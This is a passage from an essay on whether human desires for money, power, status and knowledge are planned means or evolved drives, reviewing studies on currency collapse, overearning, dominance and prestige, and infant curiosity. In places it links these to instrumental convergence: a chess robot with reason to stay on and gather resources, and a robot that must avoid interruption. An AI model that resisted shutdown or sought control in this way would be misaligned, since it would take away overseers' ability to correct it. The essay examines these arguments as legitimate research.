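But money works only if other people accept it, so it can be sensible to wait until they do before using a new form of it. Lea and Webley mention an analysis that explains the rejection of the dollar coin entirely by its usefulness. They also note that people in many countries quickly adopted credit and debit cards.

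People lose interest in a currency very fast when it becomes worthless, according to Lea and Webley, and this is the best evidence for Tool Theory. Another commentary reproduces a photograph from Germany in 1923 of a woman using a pile of banknotes as kindling. Such a collapse is outcome devaluation on the scale of a country, and the misers in William James's account would have passed this test.

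Lea and Webley reply that people lose confidence in one currency without losing confidence in money. In countries with long periods of high inflation, people stop wanting the local money but still want dollars. When the rouble collapsed after the Soviet Union ended, much of Russia went back to barter, but Central Europeans turned to dollars and Deutschmarks, which were easier to get there. To me this looks like more evidence for Tool Theory, because people replaced a currency that no longer worked with one that did, and bartered when they couldn't easily get one.

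People could abandon a collapsing currency quickly even without planning, because its learned value would also fade quickly. A model-free learner needs a run of failed trades before it stops valuing a token that no longer buys anything, but someone who shops every day could have a dozen failed trades in a week or two. The switch to dollars is better evidence of planning, because a person can want dollars before ever spending one. Such a person must be either planning or copying people who are.

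Some people stay attached to money they can't easily spend. People keep a few old coins, and Lea and Webley mention anecdotes of people who hang on "irrationally" to foreign or devalued money. Lea and Webley describe this sentimental attachment as a marginal effect, which seems right.

### Why not give your mother cash?

Young adults in Britain don't think it appropriate to give their mothers money as a present. They are much more comfortable giving a book token, which has a precise cash value but is less useful. If money were only a tool, it would be the perfect present, since the person who gets it can buy exactly what they want. There is a similar taboo on paying a neighbour for a favour.

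Lea and Webley's trade motive can explain why it feels wrong to give your mother cash. Strangers, unlike relatives, insist on exact repayment, so cash makes the gift feel like a trade with a stranger.

Their own evidence makes a universal explanation harder to defend. In Ghana, giving money is a sign of respect, and in Cyprus some occasions require it. A British daughter who avoids giving her mother cash may simply be following British rules. She may also be planning well, since a banknote would be a poor way to show that she knows her mother's taste. The psychologist David Booth pointed out in his commentary that people expect a present to suit the person who gets it, and that cash suggests the giver hasn't thought about them.

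The taboo is about when people avoid money. It shows that money has a social meaning, but not that people crave it.

### Pleasure now, purchases later

Brain scans provide more direct evidence. In a study by Samuel McClure and colleagues, the offer of an immediate token for an online bookshop activated parts of the brain associated with immediate reward, even though any book would have taken days to arrive. Lea and Webley say Tool Theory predicts the opposite, because a tool is interesting only for what it will bring later.

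Learned value explains this at least as well as a borrowed instinct. Kemp and Grace mention that single dopamine neurons, brain cells that respond to reward, also become active at a signal that predicts one. A bookshop token is such a signal for anyone who has bought books before. I think a planner could also be pleased straight away, just as people are delighted to hear that they have got a job that starts in September.

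In a commentary, the psychologist Arthur Markman and colleagues describe an experiment with smokers which suggests that the appeal of money also depends on what else a person wants at the moment. After a long lecture during which they couldn't smoke, half of the German students in the experiment stayed in the room and drank coffee, which made them want a cigarette more. The other half went outside to smoke. Both groups could buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs. The prize was three cartons of cigarettes for some students and about the same value in cash for others. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could help with the present craving.

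The students who had just smoked bought tickets for the cash fairly often, but those craving a cigarette rarely did. Markman and colleagues take this as support for Drug Theory, since a person who saw money as a tool would have realised that it buys cigarettes. The result counts against perfect planning, but it also casts some doubt on the idea of a steady appetite for money, because the appetite nearly vanished when the students wanted something else.

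### Which motive would money borrow?

Lea and Webley admit that Drug Theory is weak unless they can say which natural motives money imitates, and their two candidates, trade and play, persuaded few of the commentators. The psychiatrist George Ainslie asked how either would explain why coins look bigger than they are, or why people ignore inflation. He suggested that money excites people because it is a prize that is hard to get and that everybody takes seriously. Several of his acquaintances admitted being tempted to drive further for cheaper petrol than the saving justified, just to feel that they had won.

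Booth and Paul Bouissac both proposed that people have a hoarding instinct, which would make the pursuit of money more like the jays' storing of food. Laboratory rats hoard even blocks of wood. Bouissac also cited patients who began to collect things compulsively after damage to part of the frontal lobes. The researchers who studied them suggested that deeper parts of the brain produce a drive to collect and that the frontal lobes normally restrain it.

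Lea and Webley replied to the hoarding theory by arguing that most people don't collect money, since they save less than they intend to and misers are rare. This is a good reply, but misers were also among the clearest examples for Drug Theory.

Other commentators preferred to explain the desire for money as a wish for rank or independence. Lea and Webley rejected both explanations because money is directly involved in trade but only indirectly involved in rank and independence, though they accepted that the final list of motives might be long. Bouissac objected that it was hard to see how anyone could prove such a theory wrong. Lea and Webley conceded that this may be true of the general scheme, but said that particular versions can be tested.

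The consumer researcher Russell Belk thought the search for a money instinct misguided, because children learn to want money as they learn manners. Lea and Webley replied that, if so, people should care about the two to a similar degree, when in fact they care much more about money. They also argued that money must suit human nature unusually well, because it was invented independently fewer than twenty times yet spread to almost every society that encountered it, and no society that used it is known to have given it up. Perhaps it does, but money also becomes more useful to each person as more of their neighbours accept it, which would make it spread and last even among perfect planners.

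### Chocolates that nobody could take home

It is hard to prove that anyone in real life earns too much, because the extra money might be for retirement, emergencies or children. In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues ran experiments that removed these reasons.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could earn chocolates by repeatedly pressing a button that interrupted the music with a short noise like wood being sawn. High earners needed 20 presses for each chocolate and low earners needed 120. Participants could eat their chocolates afterwards, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

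| | Presses per chocolate | Chocolates earned | Total presses, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 20 | 10.7 | 214 |
| Low earners | 120 | 2.5 | 300 |

On average, the high earners ate only 4.3 of the 10.7 chocolates they earned. They needed just 86 presses to earn that many, so they listened to the sawing noise about 128 more times for chocolates they left behind.

Hsee and colleagues call this *mindless accumulation*: people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. The totals in the table, which I calculated from the averages, only partly fit this description. If everyone had stopped when equally tired, both groups should have pressed about equally often, but the high earners pressed less. They seem to have adjusted to the better rate of pay, though by far too little.

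A second experiment used jokes instead of chocolates, and participants had three minutes to get through all the jokes they earned. The ideal number was about 6.6, because any more went by too quickly to enjoy. Participants earned 11.3 on average. When the experimenters asked them beforehand to think about how many they wanted, they earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

So one question removed nearly all of the excess. A strong appetite for having more is a poor explanation, since it shouldn't disappear when somebody mentions it. It seems more likely that people hadn't made a plan until the question prompted them to. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports a further experiment in which some participants got a message after 12 chocolates telling them that they had reached the limit. They worked less than people without a limit and rated themselves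 happier, which suggests that people weren't pressing the button for fun.

Participants may have had more ordinary reasons for earning extra chocolates. Each one took 20 presses, so a few spares were an easy precaution for someone who didn't know how hungry they would be. Participants may also have thought that the experimenters wanted them to press the button. Hsee presents the link to real working life only as a possibility. Still, the results give us reason to doubt that everyone who keeps earning has either a reason or a craving.

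### The rich who go on saving

Real fortunes raise the same puzzle, though without the controls of an experiment. A 70-year-old woman with $100 million earning 5% a year could spend about $8 million a year and use up the money by the age of 90. If she spent $2 million a year, she would have nearly $200 million by then.

The economist Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998) that the richest households can't be saving only to pay for later spending, whether their own or their heirs'. He concluded that they either want wealth for its own sake or get something from owning it, such as power or status. Both motives can produce the same saving, but someone who keeps a fortune for the influence it gives them is using it as a means to something else, even if they never spend it.

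Economists have proposed other reasons as well.

**Bequests.** The woman may be saving for her children, or for a museum named after her. Carroll's argument counts against the idea that parents care only about what their heirs will spend, but a parent may simply want to leave a large sum. If people save mainly for their children, rich people without children should run down their wealth faster than rich parents do.

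Much of a fortune may be a company that its owner wants to run and expand. Selling shares to pay for a yacht would mean giving up some control. This explains why the owner of a growing company doesn't spend the money, but not why anyone would keep accumulating money for decades after selling the company.

**The costs of old age.** Nobody knows how long they will live or how much care they will need, so a retired teacher with $400,000 has good reason to spend cautiously. This uncertainty does little to explain the largest fortunes. Ten years of care at $300,000 a year would cost the woman $3 million, or 3% of the $100 million she has at 70.

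All three reasons are plans, and one person can have all of them at once, so observing that she saves doesn't show which of them explain it. Telling them apart would require comparisons between people who lack one or more of these reasons, such as childless people who have sold their companies and have good insurance for care. Even if such people kept saving, Carroll's two possibilities would remain. They might also have learned to value a rising balance for itself, after fifty years in which it meant that things were going well, or have inherited a norm that respectable people don't touch their capital.

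Ordinary savers mostly give practical reasons for saving. Lea and Webley cite a study in which independence was one of three overall goals. They add that people also save to help their children or to be able to lend to friends.

### Tokens for chimpanzees and capuchins

Animals have no custom of using money, so experiments with them can show what learned value does without one. In the 1950s, Roger Kelleher trained chimpanzees to work for tokens that they could exchange for food. More recently, Keith Chen and colleagues trained capuchin monkeys to trade tokens with an experimenter. Neither species had money in its past, so natural selection could not have shaped how they respond to it. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett argued in their commentary that we should expect a brain able to compare many kinds of reward to take to money, given the chance.

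Animals can learn to work for a worthless object once it brings food. But according to Lea and Webley, the token's appeal in these experiments varies with how much the animal wants what the token buys. The animals therefore don't value tokens as ends in themselves, the way Mill's miser values money.

Skinner thought that a token paired with many rewards would keep its value without depending on any one need, because an animal that wasn't hungry might still be thirsty. Lea and Webley say there is no good evidence for this in non-human animals. Nearly all the experiments used a single reward, and researchers who tried to link a token to several found it very difficult. Skinner's idea may still be true of people. Psychiatric hospitals have had great success using tokens to reward patients for certain behaviour, but the patients already knew about money, so their response can't show that pairing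 tokens with rewards was enough to give them value.

Learned behaviour can also persist because the learner never tests whether it is still needed. Kemp and Grace describe dogs that learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock and kept jumping long after the experimenters had stopped the shocks. A dog that always jumps never finds out that it needn't. Kemp and Grace suggest that some workaholics similarly work from a fear of poverty that they never test. The comparison is plausible for people who don't realise that they are safe. But long practice didn't make de Wit and colleagues' students persist once they knew that the shocks were over, so the comparison doesn't fully explain why a rich workaholic who knows he is safe from poverty keeps working.

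An experiment with pigeons casts some doubt on the trade instinct. Federico Sanabria and colleagues had the birds play a game against a computer that repaid cooperation with cooperation. The pigeons learned to cooperate, giving up an immediate gain for a later one, but only when each choice produced a signal of what the computer would do in return. Sanabria suggests that money may partly work like this signal, by connecting what people give up with what they get. If pigeons can make that connection through ordinary learning, people may not need an inherited love of trade to enjoy being paid.

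### What is left for a drive to explain

Planning explains most of the ordinary wish for money. It explains why people want money where shops accept it, drop a currency that has failed, and switch to one they have never used. None of the anomalies Lea and Webley list requires an evolved motive aimed at trade or play, and most concern how people measure, remember or give money rather than how much of it they want.

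Learned value is the best candidate for explaining the smaller part of people's desire for money that its usefulness doesn't explain, such as the pleasure of being paid before there is anything to buy. Overearning may also be partly learned, though inattention explains it better in the joke experiment. People follow rules about presents mostly because of norms, and partly because they sensibly consider how the recipient will interpret the present. Why the very rich save remains unclear, because wanting money itself and wanting the power it brings can lead them to save the same amount.

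Evolved drives probably shape what people want to do with money more than they shape the desire for money itself. People want food, safety, comfort and a good life for their children, and anyone who plans for these things will want money too. The case of money therefore supports premise 2, the claim that people come to want generic means by planning, better than the jays' food stores did. But it supports instrumental convergence less than the number of people who want money suggests, because a doctor, a missionary and a gambler all need money for food, however different their other goals are.

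## Is the wish for power and status an evolved motive?

Some very rich people may keep saving because wealth gives them power or status, but then we have to explain why they want power or status. An evolved drive is more plausible here than it was for money. Money is a recent invention, whereas many other primates compete for rank, so our ancestors probably did so long before they were human.

People gain rank in at least two ways. *Dominance* is rank gained by force or threat, and *prestige* is rank that others freely grant for skill or knowledge. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two businessmen. Henry Ford II terrified his employees with outbursts and reminded anyone who challenged him that his name was on the building. Warren Buffett guides his managers more than he controls them, and business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask for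 his advice.

### Paying a teacher with respect

Many animals threaten and fight each other over food and mates, so dominance in people needs no special explanation. Prestige is different because people defer to those they admire without being forced to. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that prestige arose because people learn so much from each other.

Copying a good hunter takes less effort than learning to hunt by trial and error, so selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful person and copy him. To copy him well, they had to spend a lot of time near him. Many learners wanted the same teacher, so they competed for his company and offered him flattery, favours and deference in exchange. Cheng and colleagues think prestige is probably unique to humans, because other animals are worse at learning from each other.

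This is a better explanation of why people defer to others than of why they want others to defer to them. Once admirers do favours for the people they admire, someone who enjoys admiration will work harder at the skills that attract it, and selection can favour that enjoyment. But anyone who notices that good hunters get favours has a reason to become a good hunter, whether or not they enjoy being admired.

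### Lost on the moon

Some researchers had argued that people can't gain influence by bullying, and others that human rank is based on force and threats. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people in the same group can gain influence either by intimidating others or by earning their respect. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member got a $5 bonus if the group's ranking scored well.

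Afterwards the students rated each other on dominance, using statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and on prestige, using statements such as "I respect and admire him/her". The table shows how strongly each rating correlated with other results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
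| Influence, as outside observers rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated (0.01), so they were separate routes to influence. Only the prestigious students were well liked.

The third row has the only measure of influence that doesn't depend on someone's impression, and its correlations are small. The measure is also imperfect, because a student with conventional opinions would have ended up close to the group's ranking without persuading anyone.

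In a second study, 59 other students watched two minutes of video from these discussions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked at a person about 2.1 seconds longer for each extra point of dominance on a seven-point scale, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige, after allowing for how much the person spoke and where they sat.

Dominance and prestige therefore both seem to work, at least among students who have just met, but we can't tell from this why people use them. Cheng and colleagues call them "strategies", by which they mean bundles of feelings, thoughts, motives and behaviour that a person needn't have chosen deliberately.

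### Does rank bring more children?

Natural selection could have built a desire for rank only if rank helped our ancestors to reproduce. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies of men who mostly lived without modern contraception or medicine. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19. For nonhuman primates, they put the link between a male's rank and his mating success at 0.80. (The abstract calls both figures correlations, but the results section gives them on a transformed scale. The human figure barely changes when converted back, while the primate one falls to about 0.66.)

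A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between men. That could still be enough for natural selection, which can build on a small advantage that lasts for thousands of generations.

The benefit of status doesn't seem to have begun with farming. People lived as foragers for most of our history, and many foraging peoples share food and stop anyone from ordering the others about. Von Rueden and Jaeggi therefore tested whether status matters less among foragers. The figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grow food in gardens, 0.18 for farmers with ploughs or similar technology, and 0.29 for herders. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

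This is good evidence that selection could have favoured a desire for rank, but not direct evidence of the desire. The studies counted height, strength, hunting skill and wealth as status, as well as political influence, and a strong man may have more children without caring about rank. The analysis also covers only men, and the results varied a good deal. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, who lived in similar conditions, did not.

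Men's status was linked more closely to how many children they had than to whether those children survived. In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden and Gurven found that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, men who were likely to win a fight had more children within marriage for their age. Influential men in the community did too, and fewer of their children died. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that both groups of men also had more extramarital affairs.

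People don't generally plan their lives around having as many children as possible, so selection couldn't have depended on their seeking rank for that reason. Selection could instead have made them want rank for its own sake. But men who already wanted sex and marriage could also have seen that influential men had more success in finding both, and sought influence to get them.

### Four tests for a fundamental motive

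In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed studies from psychology, economics and several other fields. By status they mean respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is prestige. They leave out dominance, and remark that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear. They call a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria:

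1. Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, and not only a person's mood.
2. It leads to many kinds of behaviour in many situations.
3. It doesn't derive from another motive.
4. It appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria. Business students became happier if their status rose when they moved from university to a job, and less happy if it fell. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven out of ten said they would give up a pay rise for a better job title. Filing clerks, for example, liked the title "data storage specialist". A study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected predicted well-being in every region.

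Most of this would also be true of planners who want status only for what it brings. Anderson and colleagues say that high-status people get more influence, more privileges and better access to scarce resources, and that these rewards would create a widespread motive even without an evolutionary explanation. The 123-country study is also weaker evidence about rank than it looks, because people can feel respected without outranking anyone.

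Only the third criterion bears on planning, and here Anderson and colleagues focus on one rival explanation, that people want status in order to belong. They make a good case against it, since people with high status were happier even after researchers allowed for how accepted they felt. But people might still want status as a way to get money, safety, sex or freedom.

Situations in which status can't bring any of these are more informative. A review of 208 experiments found that people's levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose most when others might judge them badly, such as when they did mental arithmetic in front of an audience. The rise was more than three times as large as in stressful tasks without an audience. Volunteers will probably never see these strangers again, so a planner should hardly care about making a mistake in front of them. The reaction looks more like a drive or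 a learned value. People have spent years in schools and jobs where looking incompetent had bad consequences, and they may not be able to switch off the reaction in a laboratory.

### What hormones can show

According to the *reciprocal model*, winning a contest raises testosterone, and higher testosterone encourages behaviour that wins or defends rank. *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort* notes that testosterone changes with the results of such contests in a range of mammals. If people share this mechanism, they may have inherited part of their desire for dominance, as Zador and LeCun supposed when they linked dominance to testosterone.

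The evidence in humans is weaker. A 2017 meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues found that winners' testosterone rose only slightly more than losers' on average, and that the difference came mainly from contests outside the laboratory. In a more famous study from 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to hold either expansive "power poses" or hunched ones. They reported that testosterone rose and cortisol fell in the people with expansive poses, while the opposite happened in the others. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found no effect on either hormone, although those who held the expansive poses said they felt more powerful.

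Even a reliable hormone response would not settle whether the wish for power and status is an evolved motive. Such a response can show that something matters to a person, but it is much weaker evidence of how it came to matter. For example, a worker's cortisol may rise at the news that the state pension will be cut, but that doesn't show that people have an evolved drive for pensions.

Prestige is a different case. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which people high in prestige tended to have lower testosterone than others. If prestige is also unique to humans, we can't have inherited a liking for it from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. The liking would have to be a newer drive, or people would have to learn or work out that prestige is worth having.

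### Power as a means

Some people seek office because they want to change something. James Polk, elected president of the United States in 1844, promised to serve only one term. In four years he cut tariffs, set up an independent treasury and acquired Oregon and California, and then he left office. That is what we would expect from someone who wanted power only as a means to those goals. But one case is weak evidence, and the promise also helped him unite his party.

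Pratto, Lee and colleagues (2011) make a more general argument for planning. They hold that power struggles recur in every society because power is how people meet their basic needs. Everyone needs food and safety, and other people often control access to them. Some people, adults more than children, can also foresee needs they don't yet have. On this account, the wish for power would be universal even if nobody had inherited a drive for it.

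If power is only a means, people should want less of it once they have what they wanted it for. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this prediction in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, which reports nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. A manager can experience her position as *influence*, because she tells her staff what to do, or as *autonomy*, because fewer people tell her what to do. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power.

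The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes a related study in which Ena Inesi and colleagues found that power and choice can substitute for each other. People without power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

These results count against a simple appetite for ruling others, since such an appetite shouldn't fade when people get something else. They fit the idea that people want power as a means to running their own lives. But satisfying one want can make another fade even if the person hasn't reasoned about how the two are connected. For example, a thirsty child stops asking for juice after drinking water. The results also don't explain why people want autonomy, which could itself be an evolved drive that people pursue by planning.

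Some evidence suggests that people are more easily satisfied with power than with prestige. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports a survey by Lammers and others of about a thousand highly educated readers of a Dutch magazine, which found that people in senior positions were less hungry for power than is commonly believed. By contrast, in an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants who were told they were among the most respected figures in their industry cared more than others did about whether their opponent in a negotiation showed them respect. A survey and a role-play aren't easy to compare, but the difference is what we would expect if people want power mostly for what it lets them do and want respect at least partly for itself.

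### Leaders who put their position first

If people want power as a means to a goal, they should give it up when keeping it works against that goal. *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which leaders could help their group or protect their own position. Most leaders helped the group. But when they could lose their position, leaders with a strong desire for dominance withheld useful information, excluded a highly skilled member, or kept a capable member from influencing the task. They did not do this when their group was competing against another.

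These leaders clearly didn't want power only for the good of the group. They may have wanted it for itself, or for some private benefit such as a say over rewards. The way they kept it looks planned, though, because they acted against the people most likely to replace them, and only when they were at risk of being replaced. That fits the mixed case, in which people want power because of an evolved drive and plan how to get and keep it. It also fits people who sought power as part of a selfish plan, so the experiments are better evidence of what leaders will sacrifice than of where their desire for power came from.

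Fights over status can do far more harm than disrupting a group task. A study of killings in Detroit, which Anderson and colleagues cite, found that threats to status were the most common trigger of deadly conflicts between men. Many began over something trivial, such as whose turn it was at the pool table. A man who was planning ahead would not risk death or prison over a game of pool.

He might take some risk for a reputation, since a man known to back down may lose much more than his turn at the table. Some of these men perhaps had a sensible aim and badly misjudged the danger. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the killings, because people in a rage don't usually consider their long-term reputation. The rage itself may be the evolved part.

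### Why do some people want power so much more than others?

People differ widely in how much they want to be in charge. Some would rather be an assistant in an art gallery than its owner. In one experiment, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in a laboratory group. In another study, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of the real groups they belonged to, such as a workplace or sports team.

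This needn't count against an evolved drive, since Tooby and Cosmides expect circumstances to affect how people express even a universal adaptation. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the pursuit of status may depend on adaptations that adjust behaviour to a person's strength, intelligence and other traits. A weak man who kept challenging strong ones would get injured and gain nothing. Anderson and colleagues add that some people who chose a low rank did so because they thought the group expected it of them.

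Planning also predicts that people will differ in how much power they want. A reformer needs more power than a poet, and someone with little chance of winning an election has little reason to stand. So the fact that people differ doesn't favour either account. A useful test would compare people who have the same chance of success but different projects. If they want power for their projects, the reformers should want much more of it than the poets.

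People differ in how much they want power, and those who want it most are the most likely to fight for it. The emperors and tycoons of history are therefore poor evidence of what people in general want.

### Rank and control

Rank is a position above other people, and power is control over what happens. They often go together, but a supervisor who got his job through his uncle may control everyone's working hours and have nobody's respect, while a much-admired colleague may control nothing. We can separate the desire for rank from the desire for power by imagining some offers.

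| Offer | Someone who wants only rank | Someone who wants only control |
|---|---|---|
| A grander title with the same duties | Accepts | Accepts only if people will obey the title |
| Real authority that nobody will ever know about | Has little interest | Accepts |
| Freedom from the boss, with nobody to manage | Has little interest | Accepts |
| Less money, but more than the neighbours have | May accept | Refuses, unless they compete for the same things |

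The office workers who preferred a title to a pay rise chose something close to the first offer. The people in Lammers and colleagues' studies wanted power less once they had autonomy, so they behaved as if they wanted the third offer.

Experiments resembling the fourth offer have produced mixed results. People often prefer a smaller income that is higher than everyone else's to a larger one that is lower than everyone else's, and they make similar choices about good looks and intelligence. They care much less about having more holiday than others. This suggests that people value rank for its own sake in things others can see. The evidence is not conclusive, because relative income also has practical uses. If ten families want the same house, for example, the richest gets it.

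Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about control. A chess-playing robot has a reason to stay on and acquire resources, but admiration would help it only if the admirers did something useful. Most of the evidence for an evolved motive concerns rank. It comes from contests between male primates, from men's success in finding wives, and from people's distress when strangers see them fail. There is less evidence about control, and it fits planning better. Premise 2, that people come to want money, power and knowledge by planning, is therefore more plausible for control than for rank.

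Much of what people call seeking power is a poor model for the coffee-fetching robot in Russell's example, because people may be seeking rank. A wish for autonomy is a closer match, since the robot has to avoid interruption to finish its task. Lammers and colleagues found that people can stop wanting power once they have enough autonomy, but most people can live as they like without controlling everyone who might interfere. Someone whose aims required other people's cooperation, or faced their resistance, would need much more control over others.

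## Is curiosity a drive or a way of serving other goals?

Knowledge is useful for almost any goal, because controlling what happens requires some idea of what is likely to happen. But people also seek knowledge they will probably never use. *A Brief History of Time*, Stephen Hawking's book about the universe, sold more than 10 million copies. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* points out that most of its readers had no practical use for a theory that unites gravity with the other forces.

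### What is a hint worth?

The *instrumental value of information* is how much it improves the result a person can expect from a decision. Suppose a prize of 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a gambler may open one. Without a hint, he can expect to win ½ × 10 = 5. A hint that always identifies the right box raises this to 10, so it is worth 5. If the hint is right only 80% of the time, following it wins 8 on average, so it is worth 3.

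Now suppose the casino has already given him one of the boxes and won't let him switch. He can expect 5 with or without the hint, so it is worth 0. If he pays for it anyway, he must want something other than a better chance of winning.

This test is easier to run than the ones for money and power, because an experimenter can make a piece of information useless by fixing the outcome in advance.

### Monkeys that want the news early

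In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave two macaques a choice of this kind. On each trial, a monkey picked one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later it got a big or a small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whichever target it picked. One colour brought up a symbol that showed which size was coming, and the other brought up a symbol unrelated to the size. After a few days of training, one monkey picked the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always did.

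Knowing the size might have helped a monkey get its mouth ready and enjoy the water more, so in a second version an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys could choose only whether to find out immediately or slightly later. They still preferred to find out immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

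A plan to get more water can't explain this, but the monkeys may not have wanted knowledge either. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that the value monkeys learned to attach to the symbols could produce the same choices. Suppose the big drink is worth 10 and the small one 2, and a symbol that doesn't predict which is coming has a pull of 6, the average. If the symbols for the two drinks have pulls of 10 and 2, the informative colour also averages 6, and the monkey has no reason to prefer it. But if good news is so exciting that the big drink's symbol has a pull of 14, the informative colour averages 8, and the monkey would choose it to seek good news rather than knowledge.

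*To know or not to know?*, a review of research on animals, reports that people and monkeys both want advance news more when they are more uncertain. This doesn't settle whether they want to reduce uncertainty for its own sake, because more uncertainty usually means a bigger gap between the best and worst outcomes, which also makes the good news better.

### Which prize would you look up?

An experiment with 257 people separated the wish for knowledge from the wish for good news. On each trial, a computer drew one prize from each of two lotteries, and the participant won their sum. Participants knew the range of each lottery and could look up one of the two prizes, but they couldn't change either. If one prize was between 200 and 220 points and the other between 0 and 200, looking up the second would leave them less uncertain about their total. So people who only wanted to know how much they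 had won should always have looked up the prize from the lottery with the wider range.

Only about 17% of participants chose what to look up by the wider range alone, ignoring which prize was likely to be higher. About half were drawn to both the wider range and the higher average, and another 18% seemed to care only about the higher average. When 140 of the participants played for losses instead, they tended to look up the smaller loss. Many people therefore seem to want not only knowledge but also the pleasure of looking forward to something good, which researchers call *savouring*.

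Looking up a prize in that task didn't require giving anything up. In another task, 90 participants could give up points to learn a prize early. They gave up some points for this useless information, but very few.

Other experiments have found stronger curiosity. *Broad brain networks* cites studies in which people risked an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity, and *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes evidence that birds and other animals give up some of their reward to find out about it in advance. *Metacognition of curiosity* reports that people also underestimate how strongly useless information will attract them, which would be odd if they were seeking it as part of a plan.

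### A car that rolls through a wall

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, studied curiosity in 11-month-old babies, who were about three years younger than the youngest children for whom there is good evidence of planning for a later need. Some babies saw a toy roll down a ramp and disappear behind a screen, where a wall blocked its path. When the screen went up, the toy was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through the wall. Other babies saw a toy pushed along a surface, and some of them saw it go over the edge without falling.

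Forty babies then had a minute to play with that toy and a new one. Those who had seen something impossible preferred the toy that had done it, while the others had no preference. Babies who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen one float tended to drop it. Each group had only ten babies, and the result for dropping fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

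*Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) tested whether babies explore the toy simply because they are excited or want to make the event happen again. Babies saw the same impossible event, but the experimenters then turned the wall round to reveal a large hole in it. These babies no longer preferred to explore the toy, and the longer they looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy afterwards.

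So the babies seem to have wanted an explanation, and they lost interest in the toy once they had one. A planner would also stop then, but it is hard to see what a baby would plan to do with the explanation. A drive to understand surprising things is more likely. Learned value is also possible, since babies of this age have spent months finding out that handling things has interesting results.

Research published in 2025 extends these findings. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page lists a paper by Cao and colleagues which reports that babies also learn better after surprising social events. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* links curiosity in infancy to mental ability in early childhood. This suggests curiosity may be useful long before a child can know that it is, although babies who learn easily may also be more curious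 because they find learning more rewarding.

### What makes people curious?

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne treated curiosity as a drive. He distinguished *perceptual* curiosity, a response to new sights and sounds that fades as they become familiar, from *epistemic* curiosity, a desire for knowledge that he thought was mainly human. He also distinguished the wish for a particular piece of information from a general wish for stimulation. In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) describe monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and rats that explore the unfamiliar parts of a maze when they have nothing else to do. According to a University of Oxford lecture handout, animals sometimes attend to new things even when this is dangerous, or when they are hungry or thirsty.

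George Loewenstein compared curiosity to hunger. In his *information gap* theory, people feel deprived when they notice a gap in their knowledge, and a little information can make them want more. The theory explains why people in one experiment were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't sure. They paid to see answers they could have had for free after the session.

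Berlyne and Loewenstein describe what sets curiosity off. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, ask what it is for, and answer that it leads people to the knowledge most likely to be useful later. Let *p* be the chance of needing the answer to some question, *c* the chance of already knowing it, and *γ* how quickly a person can learn it. In their model,

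curiosity ≈ *γ* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose all questions are equally easy to learn. The table compares a quiz in which every question is equally likely to come up with one in which *p* rises in proportion to *c*, so that familiar questions come up more often. (Only the pattern within each column matters.)

| Chance of already knowing the answer | Curiosity if all questions are equally likely | Curiosity if familiar questions are likelier |
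|---|---|---|
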